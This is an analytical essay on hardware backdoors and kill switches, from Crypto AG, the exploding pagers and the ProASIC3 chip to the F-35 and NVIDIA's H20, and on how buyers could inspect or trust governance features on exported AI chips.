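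The pagers that exploded in the 2024 attack on Hezbollah carried the brand of Gold Apollo, a Taiwanese company. *Tracking the exploding pagers used in apparent Israeli attack on Hezbollah* (MPR News, 2024) reports that Gold Apollo's head denied making them, named the Budapest company BAC Consulting as the manufacturer, and said they contained a chip Gold Apollo did not use. Gizmodo, summarizing the New York Times, reports that Israel had built the pagers itself. Israel's prime minister acknowledged that November that he had approved the operation.

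To get past a careful buyer's checks, Israeli agents hid the explosive inside the pager's battery so that X-rays would not reveal it, and created fake online stores and posts to give the new product a history, according to a Reuters investigation in The Times of Israel. Fortune (2024) reports that a former agent described using shell companies to deceive Gold Apollo and said it took two weeks to persuade Hezbollah to switch to the heavier pager.

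In Press Herald (2024), Thomas Rid, a cybersecurity scholar at Johns Hopkins University, compared the operation to Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to about 120 countries, including Iran, India and Pakistan. In February 2020, *'The intelligence coup of the century'* (Miller, 2020) and reporting by German and Swiss broadcasters revealed that the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service, the BND, had secretly owned the company.

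The two agencies rigged machines from 1970 so that they could break the codes, according to DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?*. In the 1980s, the machines supplied about 40% of the foreign communications that American codebreakers processed, according to a classified CIA history cited by Daily Sabah (2020). American and German officials did not dispute that the documents were authentic, and a Swiss parliamentary inquiry confirmed the secret ownership later in 2020.

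Customers had suspected for decades that the machines were rigged. Markoff (2009) writes in *Old Trick Threatens the Newest Weapons* that European newspapers widely reported in the 1980s that the NSA could read the machines' messages. In 1992 Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen, who knew nothing about the rigging, and held him for nine months. Even so, many governments kept buying the machines.

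### The ProASIC3 chip

In May 2012, a draft paper by two British researchers became public by accident. *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip* (Skorobogatov and Woods, 2012) described undocumented access to the ProASIC3, an FPGA from the American company Actel, which Microsemi had bought. With a secret key, someone who had physical access to the chip could change its security settings or permanently damage it. The researchers extracted the key in about a day by measuring the chip's electrical behavior. Because the undocumented access was part of the silicon, no update could remove it.

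The evidence did not support the story of Chinese sabotage that spread online. Skorobogatov told ZDNet Australia that Actel itself had inserted the backdoor. In Errata Security's *Bogus story* (2012), the security researcher Robert Graham also wrote that nothing implicated China. He thought the access was probably meant for debugging, and perhaps came with a standard circuit block that Actel had bought from another company.

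Microsemi told SecurityWeek that it could not confirm or deny the findings, and that the chip had "no designed feature" for bypassing the user's security. In a statement quoted in *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips* (Schneier, 2012), the company said it disabled the internal test facility on every chip it shipped, and that nobody could enter the facility without the customer's passcode. The researchers replied that customers had to set a special fuse to get that protection, and that Microsemi had not told customers this. They also said the same secret key worked on four of the company's product families.

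Skorobogatov later wrote in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research* that Microsemi had reviewed the findings with him and confirmed that this was the factory test interface. So the access was real, and the remaining dispute is about its purpose and how well Microsemi had locked it. Graham's innocent explanation is more likely. But customers had good reason to be angry whatever Actel had intended, because Actel had advertised that nobody could read a customer's design back out of the chip, and the researchers found that they could with some further reverse engineering.

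### Supermicro and the Syrian radar

In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had added tiny chips to server boards made for Supermicro, the California company whose servers also feature in the $2.5 billion smuggling case. According to Fortune (2018), Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the chips let spies control the servers remotely and that Apple and Amazon had found them in 2015.

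Apple, Amazon and Supermicro all denied the story. Supermicro (2021) quotes Apple's chief executive calling it "100 percent a lie" and the homeland security secretary saying her department had no evidence for it. In December 2018 an outside audit of old and new boards found no malicious chips, according to iMore's *Did China hardware-hack Supermicro servers used by Apple and Amazon?* (2018).

Bloomberg stood by the story and published a much longer one, *The Long Hack* (Robertson and Riley, 2021), based on interviews with more than 50 people. It described two other kinds of attack. Former officials said that in 2010 the Pentagon had found thousands of Supermicro servers sending data about its networks to China because of code hidden in their startup firmware. The NSA said it could not confirm the incident. The article also reported that in 2014 Intel traced a breach to a firmware update from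 Supermicro's website. Intel confirmed that it had dealt with a problem in another company's software on two of its systems.

The evidence for added chips is weaker. An adviser to two security firms said on the record that the firms had examined tampered boards for the FBI, but he was repeating what they had told him. Robertson and Riley acknowledge that no customer has admitted finding a malicious chip. Schneier (2018), in *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*, argued that if someone had added chips on a large scale, a photo of one would have appeared by then, and that there were easier ways to add a backdoor. Hackett (2021), in *Bloomberg's 'big hack' sequel only raises more questions*, made a similar complaint about the second story. Eight years after the first story, no such chip seems to have appeared in public.

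The evidence for the claim about Syria is even weaker. In September 2007 Israeli jets bombed a suspected nuclear reactor there, and Syrian radar gave no warning. Bloggers speculated that the radar's commercial processors contained a backdoor, and that someone had sent a code to disrupt them. *The Hunt for the Kill Switch* (Adee, 2008), an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, repeated this speculation and attributed it to bloggers. The article also quoted an unnamed American contractor who said that a European company had built a remote kill switch into chips for French military equipment. The magazine could not confirm that either.

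The story grew in 2009, when Markoff wrote in the New York Times that IEEE Spectrum had cited a European industry source who raised the possibility that Israel had used a built-in kill switch. The contractor's claim in Adee's article was about France, but Markoff dated the report to December 2008, so he may have meant a different article. He also quoted an unnamed American chip executive who said that Americans had given Israel the technology to disable the radar. The newspaper could not verify this, and American officials declined to discuss the attack. Early accounts had credited sophisticated jamming, which could also explain why the radar was silent.

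### Who controlled the supplier

| Case | Evidence | Where the access came from |
|---|---|---|
| Pagers | Israel's prime minister acknowledged the operation | Israel built the product and sold it through shell companies |
| Crypto AG | CIA history and Swiss inquiry | The CIA and BND owned the company |
| ProASIC3 | Both sides agree that the access existed, but not on its purpose | The American company that designed the chip |
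| Supermicro | Mostly unnamed sources, with firm denials | Allegedly factories in China and people who worked on the firmware |
| Syrian radar | Speculation and one unverified source | Unknown |

In the two confirmed cases, the spies controlled the manufacturer, so they did not have to hide anything from it. That is much easier than sabotage at a foundry, where an altered chip still has to pass the designer's tests. Crypto AG's owners could approve a weak design and send it only to the customers they wanted to spy on. According to Wccftech, the company always made at least two versions of its products: secure ones for friendly governments and rigged ones for everybody else.

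Spies can also intercept equipment on its way to the buyer. A former federal prosecutor, who also spoke anonymously, told Markoff that in the early 1980s the Justice Department altered a computer being shipped to Russia through Canada so that it would work erratically and Americans could disable it remotely.

The confirmed cases may not be typical, because thousands of exploding pagers were bound to attract attention, while a subtle change at a foundry might never be discovered. Still, a buyer with a limited budget should probably investigate who owns the supplier, who designed the security features and who handled the goods before paying a laboratory to look for extra transistors. Vetting the staff would not have been enough at Crypto AG, where most employees were honest and the owners were responsible for the backdoors.

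### Test interface, management feature or backdoor

Chip makers need access to the inside of their chips to test each one after production and find out why some fail. Graham explains that removing this access before sale would mean changing the design, which can cost millions of dollars, so companies usually leave it in place and try to lock it.

A test engineer would call the result a locked test interface, while a customer who was never told about it might call it a backdoor. Someone who steals the key can use it either way. When Skorobogatov and Woods presented their work, they distinguished trojans that an adversary inserts, backdoors that come from contractors or the design company, and undocumented features that vendors add for testing, but said that an outsider examining the chip cannot tell them apart.

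A similar argument began in March 2025, when the Spanish security company Tarlogic announced that it had found 29 undocumented commands in the ESP32, a cheap wireless chip used in many household devices, and called them a "backdoor". The Chinese manufacturer, Espressif, said the commands were for debugging and could not be triggered remotely on their own. Tarlogic soon changed its description to "hidden feature", and Espressif promised an update to remove access to the commands.

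Remote management causes the same confusion. Later in 2025, Oslo's public transport company, Ruter, tested an electric bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong. It found that Yutong could access the bus over the mobile network to update its software and diagnose faults, and concluded that Yutong could in theory use this connection to stop the bus. Yutong said it used vehicle data for maintenance. Both could be right, because a connection that lets a manufacturer update a bus's software also lets it install software that stops the bus from working.

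Intel's Management Engine, a small processor that lets IT departments repair computers remotely, has also attracted suspicion for years. In 2017 researchers found an undocumented setting that turns most of it off. Intel confirmed that it had added the setting for customers who wanted to meet the requirements of a US government security program, so some government users evidently preferred to do without the feature.

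It is hard to establish whether a backdoor was deliberate, and the answer often matters little to the holder. *Hidden backdoor in Tenda routers goes unpatched as company ignores warnings* (Uko, 2026) describes a backdoor in several models that lets someone take administrative control without a password. A programmer may have forgotten to remove it, but Tenda ignored the researchers who reported it, so the owners faced the same risk as if it had been deliberate. It is more useful to ask whether the holder knows about the access and can turn it off, and who else can use it.

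### Why a failed search proves little

Suppose someone adds a small circuit to a chip, and the circuit activates only when it receives one particular 512-bit number. There are about 1.3 × 10¹⁵⁴ such numbers. A tester who had tried a billion a second since the beginning of the universe would have covered about 4 × 10²⁶ of them. IEEE Spectrum's *The Hunt for the Kill Switch* (2008) notes that the tester probably wouldn't know the number's length either.

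Other methods don't need the secret number but have their own limits. Skorobogatov and Woods note that taking chips apart can miss a trojan that is in only a few of them. Measuring a chip's power use or timing can reveal an unexpected circuit, but only if the instruments are sensitive enough.

A buyer can prove that a switch exists by finding it, but a search that finds nothing shows only that this method found no switch in the samples tested. For example, the 2018 audit of Supermicro's boards found no added chips, but Bloomberg's sources said that only small batches had them, and Supermicro did not answer when Bloomberg asked who had chosen the samples. Boards from other batches would have passed whether or not the story was true. Likewise, a government that borrowed a friendly country's Crypto AG machine might have tested the secure version.

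Serious problems in widely used code can go unnoticed for years. *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (The Hacker News, December 2026) reported that AI models from the two companies had independently found a critical flaw in UEFI, the firmware that starts most modern computers. The flaw can let an attacker bypass Secure Boot. The article describes a flaw, not a backdoor, but a deliberate backdoor might have gone unnoticed for just as long.

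### What inspection can still do

It would be a mistake to conclude that inspection is useless. If a buyer initially thinks that there is a probability *p* of a backdoor, and the search would find one with probability *d*, then after a clean result the probability falls to

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

The table assumes a 70% chance of detection, the share of changes that the microscope inspection found at 28 nanometers.

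| Buyer's initial estimate | After one clean search | After two independent clean searches |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 1% |
| 50% | 23% | 8% |

These reductions are useful, but a suspicious government that started at 50% would still have a lot to worry about. The second search helps only if it can find things the first one missed, so repeating the same method on the same kind of sample would barely change the probability.

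The weak point is *d*. An inspector can measure it only by planting changes and seeing how many a search finds, so the measurement leaves out tricks that nobody has thought of. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set up this kind of test in 2007. According to IEEE Spectrum, one laboratory designed malicious circuits, three companies hunted for them, and another laboratory assessed the results. Such a test lets an inspector say, for example, that a search would have caught 70% of a known type of tampering. That is a much better basis for a decision than a certificate saying that a chip has no backdoors.

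Inspection also makes cheating more expensive. Suppose a chip designer gains *G* if its backdoor stays hidden and loses *L* if an inspector finds it. Adding the backdoor is a bad bet if

*d* > *G* / (*G* + *L*).

If a chipmaker would lose nine times as much from a discovered backdoor as it would gain from a hidden one, an inspection with just over a 10% chance of finding the backdoor would be enough to deter it. NVIDIA might well be in this position, because it could lose most of its foreign customers if a backdoor were proven.

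An intelligence agency has less to lose than a company if a backdoor is discovered. The CIA collected other countries' messages for decades before the public learned about Crypto AG, and the disclosure hurt the company's reputation more than the agency's budget. Israel needed the explosives in the pagers to stay hidden only until it detonated them. Inspection therefore deters a company acting for itself much better than it deters a government using that company, and a rival state buying AI chips would worry mostly about the government.

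AI may help inspectors find flaws. The UEFI flaw went unnoticed for 18 years, and models from two companies have now found it. The same tools could search an AI chip's firmware at low cost if the designer let inspectors read it. They would also help attackers look for flaws. Reading the code also does not show whether the silicon matches the chip's design.

### Declared features on AI chips

In August 2025, while Beijing was questioning the security of NVIDIA's H20 chip, the company published a blog post against kill switches and backdoors. NVIDIA distinguished optional software that the user controls, such as a phone's "find my phone" function, from a switch built permanently into the hardware. It compared such a switch to a car dealership keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

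The CAIS Action Fund instead defines a backdoor as hidden, undocumented access, and argues that location verification is not one because everybody would know about it. By that definition, an openly declared kill switch wouldn't be a backdoor either, but NVIDIA would still object to it because the customer couldn't turn it off. Disclosure and control both matter to buyers, because disclosure lets them examine a feature before the sale and control determines what they can do about it afterwards.

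Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported that some technology policy experts feared even a location-tracking requirement could eventually lead to more intrusive features. NVIDIA's distinction between optional and compulsory features has also become less clear. Neoclouds outside the United States know about its Fleet Intelligence software, but they can't really refuse it if they want more chips.

An inspector can compare a declared feature with its description, but a hidden feature has no description to test against. If NVIDIA published a description of its location check, a laboratory could record every message the chip sent, check whether it contained only what NVIDIA had described, and try to make the feature do anything else. If the laboratory found that the location check could also stop the chip, that would be strong evidence that NVIDIA had misled its customers.

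Firmware updates can change what a feature does after the laboratory has inspected it. A location check that can't disable a chip today might be able to next year if NVIDIA signs a new version. An inspection should therefore also cover the update process, and buyers should be able to examine each new version before they install it. A chip with a declared feature could also have a hidden one elsewhere.

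Disclosing a governance feature has a real drawback, though probably a smaller one than it seems. The main argument against disclosure is that a smuggler who reads the published design learns which circuits to attack. But Actel did not document the access in the ProASIC3, and two researchers still found it and extracted the key. Osborne (2026), in *AI’s hidden attack surface*, cites attacks on GPU memory and server firmware as evidence that AI security has to cover more than software. A designer should expect determined attackers to find a governance feature even if it is undisclosed.

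Actel's more serious mistake was to use the same secret key across whole product families instead of giving each chip its own.

Secrecy would also put the declared features at risk. If NVIDIA or the American government hid a kill switch behind a declared location check, its discovery would give foreign buyers a good reason to refuse both.

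## Foreign buyers' fears of a kill switch

A foreign buyer who suspects a kill switch may buy elsewhere even if there isn't one. Two disputes in 2025, over the F-35 fighter and NVIDIA's H20 chip, give some idea of how much business sellers lose this way. No government seems to have publicly named a kill switch as its reason for dropping the F-35, and some that worried about depending on the United States are still taking the aircraft. Chinese purchases of the H20 did collapse, but Beijing already wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips.

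A seller's denial is weak evidence in these disputes, because a seller with a hidden kill switch would deny it too. Buyers get more assurance from inspecting the equipment and controlling its updates. But Britain examined Huawei's equipment for ten years, with unusually good access, and still had only limited confidence in it.

### The F-35 dispute

In March 2025 the United States cut off military aid and intelligence to Ukraine. European newspapers began asking whether the United States could also switch off the F-35s it had sold to allies.

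Officials quickly denied that the F-35 had a kill switch. The Pentagon office that runs the program said "There is no kill switch", according to Breaking Defense's *No, there’s no ‘kill switch’* (2025). Belgium's chief of defense had no indication that one was possible, and the Swiss defense department said nobody could block its aircraft from outside. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, pointed journalists to the Belgian and Swiss statements by email, according to TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*. Citing them was a little circular, since Lockheed Martin surely knows more about the F-35's software than its customers do.

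TWZ found no evidence of a kill switch in any F-35. It argued that Washington doesn't need one, because cutting off support would soon have much the same effect.

### What F-35 operators depend on

Lockheed Martin keeps key data rights and limits the maintenance that customers may do themselves. Many of the aircraft's electronic boxes come sealed, and customers have to send them to approved facilities for repair.

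Operators also rely on a computer network called ALIS, which is being replaced by a newer one called ODIN. ALIS manages spare parts and loads mission data files onto the aircraft before a flight. These files describe enemy air defenses so the F-35 can identify threats and follow a route where it is hard to detect. Work on the files takes place in the United States, and American policy forbids customers from running independent tests outside the country. According to the analyst Bill Sweetman, quoted by TWZ, Britain asked for its own reprogramming laboratory and received a final refusal in 2009.

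Stacie Pettyjohn of CNAS told Breaking Defense that without updates, an F-35 could still fly but "would be much more likely to be shot down". In February 2026 the Dutch state secretary for defense suggested that an owner could get around this by jailbreaking the aircraft like an iPhone. The Aviationist's *No, You Can’t Just ‘Jailbreak’ the F-35* (2026) argued in response that cryptography and the need for continuing support strictly limit this.

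The United States has used its control over the F-35 program against a buyer before. In 2019 it expelled Turkey from the program for buying Russian air defense missiles, and withheld aircraft and parts that Turkey had already paid for.

Israel is the exception. It negotiated the right to fly its F-35s without the American network, install its own software and do its own heavy maintenance, although it still needs parts from abroad.

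The buyer of an AI chip today is much less dependent than the buyer of an F-35. NVIDIA can withhold updates, repairs and future sales, but a chip that already works will keep working, and training a model doesn't require intelligence from the U.S. government. A usage limit would make the buyer more dependent. If a chip needed a new license every week, its buyer would depend on the licensing authority more than an F-35 buyer depends on the Pentagon, because an air force that was cut off could keep some aircraft flying for a while with the parts it had in stock.

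### Which orders changed

Spain ruled out the F-35 in August 2025. A Spanish newspaper cited in Breaking Defense's *Spain rules out F-35 order, prioritizes Eurofighter and FCAS* said this was because the government wanted to invest in European industry. Spain had decided to spend 85% of a €10.5 billion defense plan in Europe, according to The Aviationist's *Spain Drops F-35 Plans, Looks to European Alternatives* (2025). One of Spain's two preferred alternatives, the planned European fighter FCAS, failed within a year. Sprenger's *After FCAS demise, Germany’s options include ordering more F-35 warplanes* (2026) reported that Germany might now buy more F-35s.

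Switzerland cut its order of F-35s from 36 to about 30 for lack of money. *Swiss cutting F-35 order by six* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports that buying all 36 would have cost another 1.1 billion francs, and that the government, citing security, rejected withdrawing from the contract. Swissinfo reports that the government did mention dependence on a single country, but as a reason to consider a second, European air defense system.

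Canada began reviewing its order for 88 F-35s early in the trade war with the United States. It has committed money for at least 16 and received its first two in October 2026. *Canada still reviewing F-35 purchase* (The Canadian Press, 2026) lists industrial benefits and new autonomous aircraft among the factors in the review. The Swedish manufacturer Saab has tried to exploit the worry about control by promising that critical mission systems information would stay in Canada under Canadian control (Ritchie, *Saab says pilot training will take place in Canada if Ottawa buys Gripen jets*, 2026).

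Portuguese officials came closest to naming the fear. The defense minister said in March 2025 that "the predictability of our allies" had to be a factor, according to Fortune (2025). A former defense minister, João Gomes Cravinho, said in September 2026 that buying the F-35 would be a serious mistake because Portugal would depend on the United States for software, updates and logistics. But an air force study reportedly ranked the F-35 first, and Portugal had not begun the formal selection, according to Valduga (2026) on the Brazilian aviation site Cavok Brasil.

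Denmark had the best reason to be suspicious, since President Trump was demanding Greenland, a Danish territory. In October 2025 Denmark announced it would buy 16 more F-35s, worth 29 billion crowns (about $4.5 billion), according to Reuters' *Denmark to Boost Arctic Defense by $4.26 billion, Buy 16 New F-35s* (2025). A month earlier it had turned down an $8.5 billion deal for American Patriot air defenses and chosen a European system. Denmark said it decided on price and timing, but the Stimson Center suspects that the strained relationship also mattered.

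Governments don't always give their real reasons, so suspicion may have prevented more sales than these statements show. Still, most existing customers stayed, largely because leaving is so hard. Justin Bronk, an airpower researcher at the London think tank RUSI, estimated that Britain would need a decade and vast investment to build a credible force without the F-35.

AI chip buyers can switch suppliers sooner than defense buyers because they replace their chips every few years. Suspicion of a kill switch could therefore affect their next order even if it doesn't affect current ones. Their main constraint is whether another supplier can provide enough good chips.

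### The H20 and Beijing's response

NVIDIA designed the H20, a less powerful chip, to comply with American export rules for China. In July 2025, soon after Washington let sales resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged backdoors. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* says the regulator was concerned about possible "tracking and positioning" functions. In its notice, the regulator also mentioned remote shutdown and pointed out that American lawmakers wanted tracking in exported chips. Beijing could already use the Chip Security Act as an argument, though the bill was then two months old and far from becoming law.

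The regulator does not seem to have published any evidence of a switch. NVIDIA denied that its chips have one, in a post in English and Chinese. It argued that a built-in switch would be a single point of failure that hackers could exploit, in chips that also run hospital scanners and air traffic radar. CPO Magazine thought the post was aimed at least as much at American lawmakers as at China.

NVIDIA's H20 sales did not recover after Washington let them resume. In August 2025, Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had urged companies to avoid the chip, especially for government work. NVIDIA sold about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October, down from $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April, before Washington blocked sales. The company blamed geopolitics and stronger Chinese competitors.

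The H200 is a harder test of Beijing's motives because it is much more powerful. In January 2026 the United States began considering licenses to export it to China case by case. The Institute for Security and Technology cites an estimate that the policy would let China buy just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make that year.

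Beijing reportedly approved only some imports and in some cases made companies buy Chinese chips as well, at a 70:30 ratio. It also told companies to avoid foreign chips unless strictly necessary. Washington has since approved sales of about 880,000 less advanced chips, including H200s, but there seems to be no public count of how many Beijing has let in.

Some of the security worry is probably real. To get an American license, the seller has to identify the Chinese companies that will use the chips, including remote users. Any government would dislike giving a rival that list. The Institute for Security and Technology expects such conditions to increase counterintelligence concerns and encourage countries to rely on their own chips.

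But a purchasing quota is an odd response to spying, because an H200 with a backdoor would leak just as much data if its owner also bought Huawei chips. The quota makes more sense as protection against a shutdown or as help for Huawei. Chinese companies had been buying the H20 since 2024 without a public warning like this one. Industrial policy was therefore probably the main reason for the lost sales, and the security accusation was a convenient justification. If so, NVIDIA would win back few Chinese customers by promising never to add a governance feature.

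### The Clipper chip

American officials have tried before to sell a chip that openly gave the government access. In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed to encrypt telephone calls. Each chip had its own key, and two agencies each held half of a copy of that key. An investigator with legal authority could obtain both halves and decrypt the calls.

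The US government never required private buyers to use Clipper. It bought thousands of Clipper phones and hoped that a market would follow, but few others wanted them because other products offered encryption without government access. Foreign buyers had even less reason to choose a phone that American investigators could tap. The project had effectively ended by 1996.

NVIDIA cites Clipper as proof that built-in access makes everyone less secure, and says researchers found flaws that malicious parties could exploit. The best-known flaw, however, let users shut out the government. Clipper attached a block of data to each call so that investigators could identify the key, and the receiving chip used a 16-bit checksum to confirm that the block was genuine. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could try fake blocks until one passed, and then use Clipper's strong encryption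 without investigators being able to decrypt the call. With only 65,536 possible checksums, finding a fake that passed took less than an hour on average. Designers of governance features should expect the same kind of attack, in which the holder keeps the useful part of the device and disables the part that serves someone else.

Opponents of the Chip Security Act say location verification would repeat the mistake of the Clipper chip. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that location checks need only a software update, that they can't read the customer's data, and that companies would run them openly, whereas Clipper used a secret cipher.

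The second reply is the strongest because an honest customer loses much less privacy to a timing check than to Clipper. Clipper gave the government access to the content of private calls, while a timing check reveals only a chip's approximate location.

The other two are weaker. Software can be just as compulsory as hardware, and easier to change after the sale. The Action Fund also says that the chip's owner would control the software, but an owner who could freely turn it off could smuggle the chip. Location verification is far less intrusive than Clipper, but it still serves someone other than the customer. Clipper failed commercially because buyers had good alternatives, so the comparison will become more worrying for NVIDIA as Huawei's chips improve.

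### Why a denial is worth so little

NVIDIA knows what it put in its chips, and the buyer doesn't. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a probability *p* that a chip has a hidden switch. NVIDIA then denies it. An honest company would certainly deny it, and so would a dishonest one, so the probability after the denial is

(*p* × 1) / (*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 1) = *p*.

A chipmaker's denial does not by itself show a foreign buyer that a chip has no kill switch. The denial carries some weight if lying could bring lawsuits or ruin the company, but less if the company expects its government to protect it or expects the switch to stay hidden.

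An honest seller can lose sales because buyers fear a kill switch. If an NVIDIA chip is worth $10,000 more to the buyer than the best alternative, and a shutdown would cost the buyer $100,000 in lost work, the buyer should choose the alternative whenever it thinks the chance of a shutdown is above 10%. NVIDIA would lose that sale even if its chips had no kill switch, so it has a reason to offer something that a dishonest company would find risky, such as letting the buyer's engineers inspect the design.

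But an inspection can't cover later firmware updates, and the US government might order NVIDIA to add a kill switch through one. This is a commitment problem, because the seller may be sincere now but can't prove that it will keep its promise once it has a reason to break it. The Chip Security Act would not solve this. The Action Fund says that the bill forbids kill switches, but the passage it quotes only says that the bill doesn't require them.

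A recent dispute over fighter jets makes promises from Washington harder to believe. Switzerland thought it had agreed a fixed price for its F-35s, and the American embassy had confirmed this. The Pentagon later called the fixed price a misunderstanding. armasuisse's *Air2030* (2025) explains that the American arms sales program doesn't allow formal dispute resolution, so Switzerland could only negotiate.

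In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its Fable and Mythos models. The cutoff was brief and needed no hidden switch, since customers use these models over the internet. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, considers the European reaction overblown. He describes the order as a hasty response to an alleged jailbreak and says Washington has less self-destructive ways to coerce its allies. He may be right about Washington's motives, but losing access would have caused customers the same problem whatever the motive. The European Union has asked for guaranteed access to American chips and models but has not received even an informal promise.

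### What a seller could offer instead

NVIDIA could publish the governance feature's design, as the developers of the Caliptra security block did, and let buyers compare finished chips with it.

An outside audit would let NVIDIA keep more of its design private, and the company names "independent validation" as part of good security. Buyers would need a say in choosing the auditor, because a Chinese or even a European customer might not trust one the U.S. government picked.

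Buyer-held keys could prevent NVIDIA from adding a kill switch on its own after the sale, if the chip accepted new firmware only with signatures from both NVIDIA and the buyer. This would give the buyer a little of what Israel negotiated for its F-35s. But a dishonest buyer could also refuse an update that fixed a flaw in the location check. As a compromise, the buyer could refuse an update and keep using the chip, but the verifier would stop accepting reports from the old firmware after, say, three months. The buyer would then have to admit inspectors instead.

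This compromise works for location verification because the chip doesn't need anyone's permission to run. It would not reassure a buyer about a usage limit, which can stop the chip without any update. Spreading the licensing keys among several states would help somewhat, but the buyer would still have to trust enough of those states.

### Britain's evaluation center for Huawei

An independent test center could do this checking continuously. The best-known example is the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre, which opened in Banbury, England, in 2010. British phone companies were using a lot of Huawei equipment, and the government worried about Chinese access. Huawei paid for the center and employed its staff, who held British security clearances. They could examine Huawei's source code, with guidance from British intelligence officials. From 2014, an oversight board led by a senior intelligence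 official published a yearly report.

The early reports were reassuring, but in 2018 the board said it could give only limited assurance that the risks to national security were under control. In 2019 it described serious and systematic defects in Huawei's engineering. One product contained 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, so fixing a flaw in OpenSSL could mean finding and replacing dozens of copies. Officials did not think the Chinese state had caused these defects.

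The center also had trouble confirming that it was reading the right code. Equipment runs binaries, the machine instructions generated from source code. To check that the source code matches, inspectors generate the binaries themselves and compare them with those in the equipment. Huawei's process was so disorderly that in 2019, nine years after the center opened, the board still couldn't be confident that the code it had examined was the code in British networks.

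In July 2020 the British government banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of that year and gave phone companies until 2027 to remove what they already had. American sanctions were about to force Huawei to change its chip suppliers, and British officials no longer believed they could check equipment made with the new chips, though the government had not announced finding a backdoor.

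Over ten years of access, Britain learned about Huawei's flaws in detail, which helped phone companies fix some of them, but it never became confident enough to settle whether the equipment could be trusted. Huawei gained little commercially from its openness. It paid for a laboratory that publicly criticized its engineering, then lost the market for a reason outside the laboratory's control.

A test center for AI chips could avoid some of these problems. It should examine only the governance feature and its update process, which involve far less code than a phone network. Before NVIDIA sells any of the chips, it should have to show that the published code produces exactly the firmware on them. Several buyer countries could pay for the center together and appoint its staff. Even then, they would mostly learn how well NVIDIA had built the feature, and only a little about what the US government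 might order later.

### Lost sales and new sales

Critics argue that mandates push buyers toward rivals. American trade associations say tracking requirements would make their members less competitive. Tech Policy Press adds that honest companies would bear most of the burden and that a tracking system could expose sensitive sites to attackers. Reiners sees a similar danger in Europe, where fear of American control makes cheap Chinese AI models more attractive.

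The Action Fund argues the opposite: location checks could let the government approve more sales, and buyers who now get nothing would then have less reason to turn to China. Without the checks, it says, the government must either refuse sales to countries where smuggling is common or accept that some of the chips will reach China. The Action Fund also notes that China can't yet make enough chips to supply the world.

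Both effects could happen at once. Suppose NVIDIA sells two million chips a year abroad and a location mandate drives away 3% of that business, or 60,000 chips. Total sales would still rise if the mandate led Commerce to approve more than 60,000 chips that it would otherwise refuse. That is fairly few compared with the 880,000 chips it has approved for China.

China probably won't be persuaded, because it wants to replace American chips whether or not they report their location. The argument matters more for countries such as Malaysia, India and the Gulf states, which want NVIDIA's chips and have no comparable industry. Many of their companies would probably accept a location check, particularly one their own engineers could examine, if it got them a reliable supply.

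The weakness in the Action Fund's argument is that the new sales depend on a later decision by Commerce. The bill would impose the checks, but it does not seem to guarantee buyers anything in return. Congress could fix this by exempting chips with verified locations from some licensing requirements. Washington could also offer Europe the access guarantee that Brussels has requested, in exchange for location checks.
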